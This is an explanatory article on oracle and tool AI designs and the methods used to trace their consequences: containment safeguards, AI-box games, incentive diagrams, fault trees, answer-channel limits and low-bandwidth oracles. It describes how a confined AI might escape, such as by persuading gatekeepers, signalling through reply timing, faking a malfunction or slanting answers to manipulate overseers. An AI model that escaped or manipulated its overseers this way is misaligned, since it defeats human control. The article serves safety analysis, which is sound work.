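# Oracle and tool AI designs and what is said to follow from them

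## What oracle AI and tool AI are

Oracle AI and tool AI are two proposed ways of building a very capable artificial intelligence without letting it act on the world by itself. An oracle answers questions, while a tool works out information or plans and shows them to a person, who decides whether to use them. Both proposals respond to the worry that a machine far better than people at reaching goals would be very hard to stop if its goals turned out to be wrong. Supporters hope to keep most of the intelligence and leave out the acting. Critics doubt that intelligence and action can be separated so easily, or that advice from such a machine would be harmless even if they could.

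### A route planner and a car

A route planner such as Google Maps considers several possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the route with the best score. The driver can follow it, ask for a different one, or ignore it. A self-driving car may use the same code to search over routes, but it sends the result to the steering and the brakes.

The car is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The planner on the phone is a *tool AI*, a system that computes and presents information or plans but leaves every action to a person. An *oracle AI* is a system whose designers intend its answers to questions to be its only effect on the world. The planner would be close to an oracle if a driver could only type "how long to the airport at five o'clock?" and read off a number. The phone and the car differ mostly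 in their *affordances*, the means of acting that somebody has given a system. The car has a steering column and the phone has a screen, which is also an affordance, as web access or a bank account would be.

The Google Maps example comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, whose page *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tools bring similar problems of specification and safety.

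Karnofsky described the difference as two programs that share a first step. Let *D* be a fixed body of data and *P* some quantity the user cares about. Step one predicts, from *D*, what each available action *a* would lead to, and picks out the best:

A = the action *a* for which *P*(predicted outcome of *a*, given *D*) is highest.

In the second step, an agent executes A, while a tool shows the user A, the effects it would probably have along the way, and other actions that scored well. The tool is instructed only to report what would make *P* large in the world, not to bring that about. Karnofsky therefore argued that there is no reason to expect it to deceive, though it can still misread a question and rank the wrong option first. Some people worried that a tool would have to go out and gather data. He answered that it can take *D* as given and, if more data would help, list gathering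 it as another suggestion.

All of this depends on programmers being able to separate step one from step two. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software allowed this. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, for example, could speak its answer on *Jeopardy!* or just list its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works this way. His view fairly described software that people write by hand, but it is less obviously true of neural networks. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), describes these as mostly an enormous set of inscrutable numbers. Training can produce the scoring and the choosing together, without a programmer marking where one ends and the other begins.

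The difference between a tool and an oracle is less clear than it looks, and Karnofsky changed his view of it. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) exchanged a year before the essay, he told Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, that he thought of his all-purpose Google Maps as a form of oracle. By 2012 he distinguished the two. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents with goals so carefully designed that they "wished" to answer well, whereas his tool had no wishes. Tallinn had already doubted that the distinction was so clear, since an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI system contains subroutines that maximise something. A user looking at an answer on a screen can't tell these cases apart. The definitions above classify systems by their outputs, but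 much of the disagreement about oracles and tools concerns the process that produces those outputs.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four types of AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, calls these types "castes". A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, like a car that drives its owner to the station and parks. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping a city's traffic flowing for years without further instructions. Bostrom thought tools were less safe than their name suggests, because a powerful search process inside one could find a dangerous solution or start to behave like an agent without anybody having planned it.

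### Agency as a matter of degree

More recent writers have mostly stopped using lists of kinds, which suggest sharp boundaries. *The Scientist AI*, a 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the system that the research organisation LawZero is building. The overview bases agency on three "pillars", and a system can have more or less of each.

Systems can differ in their affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently.

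Goal-directedness is the hardest property to define, but an example of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) helps. Suppose the program reads medical scans and gives the probability of a tumour. Ordinary training scores it by the probability it gave to the correct answer, and it does best under that score by reporting the true chance, *p*. Fornasiere and colleagues say that such a classifier has no goal. If the developers instead count every tumour case double, the best-scoring answer becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so the program reports a one-in-three chance of a tumour as one in two. The program is now biased towards one answer, and on LawZero's account that bias is a preference. A language model that only models the distribution of human text is like the first classifier. But developers can easily give it goals by training it on instructions or human ratings, or through scaffolding,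 the software that connects a model's outputs to other programs.

On this view, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, affordances and goals, and removing any one should take away much of the risk. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with affordances but no goals has no reason to push toward any particular outcome. LawZero wants systems with plenty of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. A system with no affordances at all is useless, however, because nobody can read its output. Once somebody reads it, the system has an affordance, and how much it can affect the world that way depends on the reader.

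Aguirre uses a different set of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the real danger comes from systems that are high in all three. Tool AI is AI that isn't high in all three and that people can control. For him, control requires people to make the important decisions themselves. If a system does act autonomously, its makers must provide a guarantee, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Even a system that meets these conditions is safe only in the sense that a chainsaw is safer than a pet tiger.

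These accounts differ on how to classify even ordinary systems. Aguirre counts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic tools because it is neither general nor especially capable. But the bot places bids without asking anyone, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's test. Karnofsky's examples of tools include Rybka, a chess program that only displays its best move, while Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A harder case is a highly intelligent system with broad knowledge that only answers questions. Bostrom would call it an oracle, and Aguirre includes "passive 'oracles'" in his category of tools. LawZero's classification would depend on how the developers trained it, since a system trained on human approval may well have acquired preferences about how people receive its answers.

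Two people can agree that "tool AI is safe" while one pictures a simple bot that acts on its own and the other pictures an extremely intelligent system that never acts. Arguments that the simple bot is safe don't apply to the extremely intelligent system.

Deployed systems have made the labels even less precise. In March 2025 Aguirre described general-purpose AI up to then as mostly a loyal assistant that took no actions on its own, partly by design but largely because the models weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex tasks. He also saw the companies turning towards agents. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues listed coding agents among the systems that already do harm through mistakes. The same model that answers questions in a chat window can search the web, edit documents and run programs once a developer connects it to them. "Oracle" and "tool" now describe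 a model's setup, which can vary from one product to the next.

### Three families of safeguard

The designer of an oracle AI also has to make sure that it only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviews methods for doing this, and Armstrong's shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, groups them into three types.

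Capability control limits what the oracle can do, learn or transmit. The crudest methods are to give it no robot arms, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals and, for more cautious builders, add explosives and a concrete bunker. Armstrong likes crude measures because a clever machine might hack an advanced lock, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". Other methods include narrowing the range of permitted answers and resetting the machine after each run. He thinks restricting the oracle's inputs is probably less useful, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the questions alone.

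Motivational control shapes the oracle's goals so that it has no inclination to leave the box or slant its answers. According to Armstrong, builders can teach safe behaviour through reward far more easily than they can specify it as a formal goal, but it is then far harder to check what the machine has learned than it would be to check a formal goal.

Checks and balances are meant to catch an oracle that has already begun to misbehave. The operators might verify a random sample of its answers, choosing the sample only after it has answered. They might put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them happen to tell the same one. They might also leave something tempting in a forbidden place and watch whether the oracle goes after it. Armstrong expects this last check to work on an unintelligent machine but to be nearly useless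 against a superintelligent one.

Armstrong writes that engineers probably know how to do capability control already and that checks are too uncertain to rely on, so the main room for improvement is in motivation. This is a slight problem for the oracle idea, because much of its appeal was that builders might not have to get the oracle's motives right. Armstrong grants that solving motivational control completely would mean having a "friendly AI", one whose goals fit human ones, which is the problem the oracle was supposed to postpone. He argues that the safeguards add up, and that even partial progress on motives helps when capability control is also in place.

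The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Armstrong's shorter paper makes the first claim more firmly, calling oracles "strictly safer". That seems right if we compare the same machine with and without a box, because the box removes some ways out and adds none, but it may not hold if the box makes people careless. Armstrong worries about the oracle's conversations with its keepers. It could talk them into releasing it, hide a trap in a technology it has designed for them, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

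For the first of these he cites role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who each received ten dollars if they refused to let him out. Yudkowsky got out in three of the five games. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence about a guarded laboratory, but they make it hard to claim that a text channel is safe just because it carries only text.

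### Why an oracle might be easier to specify

Armstrong's best argument for oracles is that people with very different values would agree on what a safe one is. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, nationalists and various religious groups each set out to build an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, because it would act on them, and the results would differ wildly. If the same groups were asked for a safe oracle, he says, they would all describe an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

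Armstrong roughly measures the difference in difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Human values need a very long description, and an oracle's specification can leave most of it out, so by this measure a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" than a safe oracle. He doesn't ask anyone to take the figure literally. Even without it, a specification that can skip the contested questions of ethics has fewer places to go wrong.

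It's unclear how much shorter the specification gets, because "stays in its box" takes much more to express in code than in English. Armstrong shows why in his discussion of rule-based control. The rule must define the oracle, and that definition presumably covers copies of its program, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave the same way, and collections of parts that would do so if someone put them together. The rule also needs notions of place, time and cause that the machine understands as its makers do.

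"Answers accurately" is also underspecified. Most questions have many accurate answers, which differ in what they mention first and what they leave out, and Armstrong accepts that an oracle could steer human development through the content of its answers. Ruling out that steering would bring back some of the contested values, since somebody has to decide which influence is improper. Some oracle designs rely on a well-designed wish to be helpful, and Karnofsky thought such a goal would probably be as hard to construct as friendliness itself.

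The argument holds as a comparison between oracles and agents. An agent's builders have to decide what outcomes it should pursue in the world, while an oracle's builders can leave much of that decision to the people who read its answers. But those people disagree with each other. Armstrong's libertarians and communists, for example, might accept the same oracle and then ask it how to defeat each other.

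## Ways to trace what follows from a design

Supporters of oracles say that confinement will work, and critics say that the oracle would persuade people to release it. Both are *stated consequences*, claims about what would follow from adopting a design, and both skip several steps between the design and the result. People who disagree about the result often disagree about only one of those steps, so it helps to write the steps down. Researchers have done this with diagrams of a system's incentives, maps and trees of an argument's premises, and scenarios.

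### Incentive diagrams

Suppose a health ministry uses an oracle to forecast how many people hospitals will admit with flu next January. The minister reads the forecast and decides how many extra wards to open. At the end of the month the hospitals count their admissions, and the developers give the oracle a reward, a score that training pushes upward. The closer the forecast came to the count, the higher the reward. The chain of effects is:

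answer → minister's decision → admissions → reward

Another arrow runs straight from the answer to the reward, because the score compares the answer with the count.

An *incentive diagram* is a graph in which one node stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for its reward, and the rest stand for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and the arrows may not form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "causal influence diagram".

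The diagram makes it possible to check for a *control incentive*, a reason to influence something because doing so raises the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over some variable X if and only if it contains a path of this form:

output → … → X → … → reward

If there is no such path, the system cannot gain anything by influencing X, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, then some set of numbers exists under which the system does gain. Finding a path is therefore only a warning, while finding none settles the matter, provided the diagram is right. (The 2021 paper calls this an "instrumental control incentive"; *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had used the shorter name.)

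In the ministry's diagram, the path runs through both the minister's decision and the admissions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the oracle can answer either 5,000 or 9,000. If it answers 5,000, the minister opens no extra wards, and the hospitals admit 4,000 people in a mild winter or 6,000 in a harsh one, so the forecast is wrong by 1,000 either way. If it answers 9,000, she opens thousands of beds, doctors fill them with milder cases they would otherwise have sent home, and admissions come to within 100 of 9,000. The oracle therefore earns more reward for answering 9,000, even though 5,000 is the better guide to how much serious flu there will be.

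The formal definition of a control incentive covers this case. A system has a control incentive over X if its expected reward changes when its highest-reward answer stays fixed but X alone behaves as if the system had answered differently. In this example, the forecast stays at 9,000 but the minister acts as though she had read 5,000. The hospitals then admit 4,000 or 6,000 people, and the forecast misses by 4,000 on average instead of by 100 at most. The oracle's high score depends on its effect on the minister, although nobody gave it the goal of filling hospitals.

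Everitt and colleagues give a similar example from social media. A system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, and the posts also affect the user's opinions. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

The oracle would also score better if it could choose a strain of flu that is easy to forecast, but this doesn't count as a control incentive because no arrow runs from the forecast to the virus. It would count under decision analysts' older and wider notion of the "value of control", which is what somebody should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set a variable for them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that it uses the narrower notion because an incentive is supposed to help predict behaviour, and so should cover only things the system can influence.

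### What each restriction does to the chain

A narrow answer channel restricts the link from the answer to the minister's decision but doesn't remove it. The ministry might allow only three answers: fewer than 5,000, between 5,000 and 8,000, or more than 8,000. The oracle can no longer attach a persuasive argument or a design for a new ventilator. But if only the top answer makes the minister open wards, that answer will always come true, while each of the others comes true in half of all winters. The oracle still has an incentive to slant the forecast, and the narrower channel only limits what else it can do. An incentive diagram can't show that improvement, because an arrow is either present or absent.

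The ministry could instead seal some forecasts, chosen at random, until February and have the developers reward only those. A sealed forecast can't affect the minister's decision, and the admissions that follow an open forecast don't affect the reward. The idea behind this design, called a *counterfactual oracle*, is that there is never a complete path from the forecast, through the decision and the admissions, to the reward.

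Training that ignores consequences removes the link from admissions to reward. The developers train the oracle on records of past winters and never use the effects of its own forecasts to correct it or to choose between versions of it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar repair for the recommender. Its developers train a separate model of what the user likes and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The repair works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would have clicked. If the developers fit it to data from people whom earlier posts had already changed, the reward will still reflect the influence of those posts. The ministry would have the same problem with records from winters in which the minister was already following the oracle.

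Human approval is harder to classify. Suppose a panel of doctors must pass each forecast before the minister sees it. A refusal breaks the link between the answer and her decision, but if the panel agrees, the path runs through the panel, and the test now also allows a control incentive over the panel's judgement. If the developers also use the panel's approval as the reward, the path shortens to one from the answer to the panel to the reward. Everitt and colleagues connect this case with computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward.

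If the ministry connects the oracle to the hospitals' booking software so that the oracle can open beds itself, this adds an arrow from the output straight to admissions. The short list of answers and the panel protect only the route through the minister. Training that ignores consequences still works, because the new route also ends at admissions and never reaches the reward. Sealing the forecasts works only if somebody also disconnects the booking software on the sealed occasions.

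### What the diagrams leave out

Drawing an incentive diagram requires a list of variables, the causal links between them and a statement of what the reward depends on. The diagram then shows which variables the system could have a control incentive over. The method doesn't require any quantities, which helps when the system doesn't exist yet, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't compare the strength of different incentives.

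The method also depends on knowing the causal links. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers choose many of these when they design a system and its objective. Links outside the developers' control are easier to miss. If newspapers print the ministry's forecast and the diagram has no node for newspapers, the test will give a false all-clear. Relationships that change over time also fit badly into the diagram, as when a minister slowly learns that the forecasts run high.

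Some harms involve no control incentive. For example, a frightening forecast might keep people away from their doctors even if this has no effect on the oracle's reward and so gives the oracle no incentive to keep them away.

The most serious gap, at least for claims about very capable systems, is that the definition describes a system that maximizes the reward in the diagram. A trained neural network may fail to maximize that reward, or may have learned a different aim during training. Developers can therefore cut every path to the reward in the diagram and still have a system that pursues an aim the diagram doesn't include.

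### Argument maps

An incentive diagram covers one system and its surroundings. Many arguments about oracles and tools depend on broader questions, such as whether advanced AI will be agentic or how fast it will improve. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main hypotheses in debates about AI risk. The MTAIR project then expanded their map and published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

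Each node on the project's map is a claim that people can dispute, a research programme that might help, or a catastrophe. An arrow from one claim to another means that learning about the first should change one's probability for the second. The first needn't cause the second, and the project describes its map as "not a causal model per se". Arrows on a similar-looking map can therefore mean something different.

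The project's example starts with the debate over whether high-level machine intelligence will behave as an agent. The answer affects how plausible it is that such a system would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed is a separate debate, which partly determines whether capability could rise very fast, and that affects the probability of a catastrophe. Somebody who expects tool AIs not to become agents will put a lower probability on agent-like behavior, the first step in this chain. But the map also has a node for gradual loss of control, which doesn't require any one system to seize power and might still happen in a world full of tool AIs.

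An argument map draws on published arguments and conversations with experts, and it is mainly useful for finding *cruxes*, the premises on which a disagreement turns. Two officials who disagree about buying the ministry's oracle may find that they differ only on whether the panel would notice a slanted forecast. They can't use the map to settle that question, and it can't include premises that nobody has thought of. The MTAIR project titled one section of its introduction "The Model is (Already) Wrong".

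The project also planned to collect probabilities from experts and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times and counts how often each outcome comes up. This was still mostly a plan in 2021. The 2022 report describes a first version of the software that can take probability estimates.

### Fault trees

Engineers have broken failures down into numbered parts for much longer. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted result, the "top event", and works backwards to the combinations of events that would produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the method's first large-scale use was an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

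Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree for a superintelligent AI that takes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People try and fail to give the AI safe goals, or don't try.
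- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum place oracle AI under containment, as a form of "confinement", a restriction built into the AI itself that makes escape less likely. Supporters and critics can therefore argue specifically about whether containment would work. Since all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe, a perfect box would be enough even for an AI with terrible goals. But Barrett and Baum also list ways a box might fail. Besides persuading a gatekeeper, the AI might find a way to interact with the world that the designers didn't foresee, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody switches off the containment. They also include a branch in which the developers don't use any containment, which a better oracle design wouldn't address.

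Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain. The choice of gates is also uncertain. They first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the superintelligence gets out, and then restate this with *and*. The second version seems right, since an AI must become superintelligent before it can escape as a superintelligence. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails would be 75% with OR and 25% with AND. Elsewhere in the tree, where they didn't know which gate was correct, they drew one labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility.

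### Why the branches can't simply be multiplied

A small tree for the health ministry shows what can go wrong once numbers do go in. The top event is that the minister wastes the winter budget because of a slanted forecast. Three conditions must hold together: the oracle slants its forecast, the panel would miss a slant, and the minister would act on what the panel has passed. Give each an invented probability of 20%. If the three are independent, the probability of the top event is:

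0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is a little under 1%, which many ministries would accept.

But one fact might affect all three conditions, namely how good the oracle is at predicting people. Say there is a 20% chance that it is very good at this. In that case each condition has an 80% chance of holding, because the same skill helps the oracle to find a profitable slant, to get it past the doctors and to word it so that the minister acts. If the oracle is not so good, each condition has only a 5% chance. The overall probability of each condition is still 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. The top event, however, now has a probability of:

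0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.1024 + 0.0001 = 0.1025

The risk has gone from about 1 in 125 to about 1 in 10. An expert who considered each condition separately would have given the same 20% in both versions, so estimating each one more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error. Dependence can also make the product too high, because a panel that knows the oracle is skilful may check its forecasts more carefully.

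Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model with useful skills for writing malware will probably also have skills for evading detection. The work of correcting for this grows quickly because each relationship needs its own estimate. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45. Sometimes the estimates are so uncertain that adding them cancels the benefit of the correction. Bayesian networks, graphs that give each event a probability for every combination of the events it depends on, can represent dependence directly, but their tables can grow exponentially and their standard form can't include feedback loops.

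Even a tree with the right dependences shows the risk at only one moment, while defenders adapt and attackers change their methods. A tree also counts only the routes that somebody put into it, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of these models give something more like a lower limit on the risk. Nobody can check the result against past records, as an insurer can with a flood model, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues favour building several different models and looking for agreement. If two models give different estimates of a risk but rank the same safeguard first, the ranking may be good enough to act on.

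Human experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have begun to ask language models for the probabilities instead. This uses a model as an oracle about the risks of systems like itself. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, particularly if more capable models start to recognise when someone is evaluating AI.

### The Tool AI Pathway

A scenario follows one possible course of events and gives concrete detail where the other methods stay abstract. The best-known example on this subject is probably the Tool AI Pathway, one of two scenarios in Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. The institute is a non-profit that works on emerging technologies.

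The scenario assumes that people choose to "scale tools, not agents". In it, developers build advanced systems that stay controllable, have limited agency and are often narrow in scope. These systems deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The timeline runs to 2035. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about milestones along the way, and the questions stay open until 2030.

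The trade-off is that society goes without highly general, autonomous systems, and whatever only they could provide, for as long as the arrangement lasts. Income distribution is another difficulty. Poverty remains a problem in the scenario even though national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens. The robot fleets are a little surprising in a world of tools, because they would presumably act without asking a person about each movement, so the scenario's idea of a tool is looser than Karnofsky's.

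Nearly every expert the project interviewed preferred this kind of future, "at least for the near term". A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post was surprised, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, but noted that the survey question implied a permanent ban. Someone from the project agreed that this could explain the difference, since the interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that keeps open the option of building AGI later. Their preference therefore supports delaying AGI much more than it supports using only tools permanently. The 13 named contributors include Anthony Aguirre, who had already argued for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human*, so agreement among them is only weak evidence of what experts in general think.

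The interviews are even weaker evidence about what will happen. Foresight Institute says it designed each scenario to be "plausible given specific conditions", and elsewhere calls the scenarios starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". To turn a scenario into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how likely its conditions are. A scenario can't be more probable than its least probable step. If there were a 20% chance that developers choose tools over agents, the whole scenario would have at most a 20% chance, however sensible the rest of it was. Extra detail makes a scenario easier to imagine, but each new detail also has to come true. The Metaculus questions do produce forecasts, though only for single milestones.

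Other groups use scenarios to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares economic growth in two deliberately extreme worlds, one with only assistive tools and one with agents that can do tasks at least as well as people and copy themselves. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios that range from a plateau in AI capability to a rapid takeoff. It presents them as a way to see which policy problems follow from which assumptions. Such a scenario can be helpful even if it never comes true, because a reader can find the step at which a plan fails and ask what would have to be different.

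### Four questions for any design

All three methods depend on what people put into them, so a claim about an oracle or tool needs the same few things stated openly, whichever method produced it:

1. What does the design restrict?
2. What do its supporters or critics say will follow?
3. On what assumption?
4. On what evidence?

The ministry's restriction is that the minister sees only forecasts that its panel of doctors has passed. Supporters say that slanted forecasts will then never reach her, which assumes that the doctors can recognise a slant. To test this, the ministry could plant slanted forecasts among the real ones and count how many the doctors catch. A good score would show that the panel can catch slants invented by civil servants. The ministry would still have to decide how far that result applies to slants from a machine that is much better than civil servants at predicting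 how doctors will react.

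## Limiting what the system can say

The health ministry's panel judges each forecast after the oracle makes it. A designer can also limit beforehand what the oracle can send. The 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom covers several such limits, including walls around the machine and rules about what people may ask it.

### Walls and hands

A metal cage would block unauthorised signals, and having no robot arms would stop the oracle from building things. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong would also deny it nearly all control over equipment with moving parts, in case it used that equipment to start manufacturing. He thinks an oracle in a well-designed physical box could escape only by influencing the people outside.

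An isolated oracle can still affect the physical world through people who act on its answers, as when an engineer builds a pump from a blueprint it supplied. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 paper for the view that isolation gives little guarantee of safety when the oracle's goals conflict with those of its users. It also asks why such an oracle wouldn't try to change its own containment. People have to maintain that containment, and the oracle may be able to communicate with them.

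Armstrong also considers running the oracle on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, so that an oracle that broke out of one simulated computer would only reach the next. He expects this to help if both the oracle and the questions people ask it are highly technical. An oracle that discusses everyday human affairs could presumably work out more easily which layer was real.

### The AI-box games

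Armstrong's evidence that text alone might be enough for an AI to get out is a set of games in which Yudkowsky, playing the boxed AI, persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him. Yudkowsky published suggested rules in 2002, after the first two games. The players talk in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count.

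Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI than a real escape would be. For example, the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine. Other rules make it easier. One gatekeeper has sole power to open the box and can't consult real friends or colleagues. The AI player decides how any test of the AI turns out. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

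Armstrong gives the stake as ten dollars, but that was right only for the first game, and the second was for twenty. Before the last three games, people had offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one of those three and lost two.

The players agreed to reveal only the outcomes. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out, but the secrecy also means no one can check whether the same arguments would work on trained staff. In 2002 he would play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

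Even if we treat the five games as a random sample, three successes out of five are consistent with any true success rate between about 15% and 95% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Games between other people have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out, while *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes one in which the AI failed to escape. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

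### Counting the bits

A designer who doesn't trust the gatekeepers can limit what the oracle can say to them. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists yes/no answers among the controls researchers have proposed, and Armstrong suggests allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

If an oracle must choose each answer from *N* options, the answer carries at most log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. With three options, that is about 1.585 bits, so a thousand answers carry at most 1,585 bits. Plain text usually takes eight bits per character, so this is enough for about 200 characters, or a couple of sentences. If a two-hour chat runs to 20,000 characters, the oracle would need to answer about 100,000 questions to send the same amount of text.

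This figure covers only the signals the designers know about. If the oracle can also choose whether to reply after one second or two, it has six possible signals per question instead of three, and its answers to a thousand questions can carry up to 2,585 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would prevent it from signaling through the delay.

Short answers also tempt people to ask more questions. Suppose they want a probability to three decimal places. There are about a thousand possible values, so a direct answer carries roughly 10 bits. They could instead ask yes/no questions that each halve the remaining range, starting with whether the probability is above a half. After ten questions they would have about the same precision, and the oracle would have sent the same 10 bits. If "undetermined" is also allowed, ten answers could carry nearly 16 bits. Armstrong recognises this trade-off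 between longer answers and more questions. Short answers still have the advantage that people can stop partway.

The larger problem is that bits measure how many options an answer chooses between, not how much depends on the choice. Suppose a laboratory asks whether each of eight approaches to a disease will lead to a treatment, and the oracle answers "undetermined" seven times and "yes" once. The oracle has sent fewer than 13 bits, but the laboratory may spend ten years on the approach that got the "yes", even though the oracle made no argument for it. A dishonest "undetermined" is also particularly hard to detect. A false "no" is exposed when the approach works, but to show that "undetermined" was dishonest, the laboratory would have to know what the oracle was able to work out.

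### Wiping the memory

A reset returns the oracle to a saved state after each question. It can't remember its earlier answers, so it can't easily win someone's trust over many answers and then exploit it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* describes this as preventing "long-term social engineering".

However, the people still remember earlier answers, and if they include those answers in the next question, they give the oracle back some of its history. A steady bias can also persist without memory, since a program that leans towards "undetermined" on one kind of research will lean the same way every time somebody restores it.

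*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a small mathematical model of how influence can build up. In each round, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, the person always picks the hard task. An oracle sends one message per round, and ε measures its influence. The person is guaranteed only 1 − ε per round, which falls to 0.7 once ε reaches 0.3.

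At the start, ε is zero because the person ignores the oracle, and a safety check done then finds nothing wrong. Each later message is also acceptable on its own, yet ε can keep rising. To build influence, the oracle has to give something up now to gain more approval later, so this is worthwhile only if it gives enough weight to future rounds.

This suggests that shortening the oracle's horizon could help. A reset shortens its memory instead, and an oracle with no memory might still prefer answers that benefit its later copies. In the model, the length of the horizon also stops mattering if the oracle can build influence without giving up anything in the present round.

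### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) combined short answers with a reward that covers only one question at a time. The oracle has to choose from a short list of answers fixed in advance. Armstrong called this design "on-policy" in the paper and later called it the *low-bandwidth oracle*.

He assumes the worst about the machine. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to get out, and there is some argument that would persuade its user, Alice, to release it. Since nobody knows what that argument is, Armstrong replaces it with a secret key and adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees every answer Alice sees. If Eve learns the key, the oracle gets its maximum reward. Alice's task is then to keep each answer too short to contain the key. She proceeds as follows:

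1. She writes a list of permitted answers, short enough that naming one takes fewer bits than she thinks the key has.
2. She decides how she will score the answer once she knows what happened.
3. The oracle names one item on the list.
4. Alice waits for the outcome, works out the score and gives the oracle its reward, which ends the episode.
5. Only then does she ask anything else.

For example, Alice might list 20 companies and ask which one's shares will do best this year. Naming one takes about 4.3 bits. At the end of the year she ranks the shares and pays

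reward = (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1),

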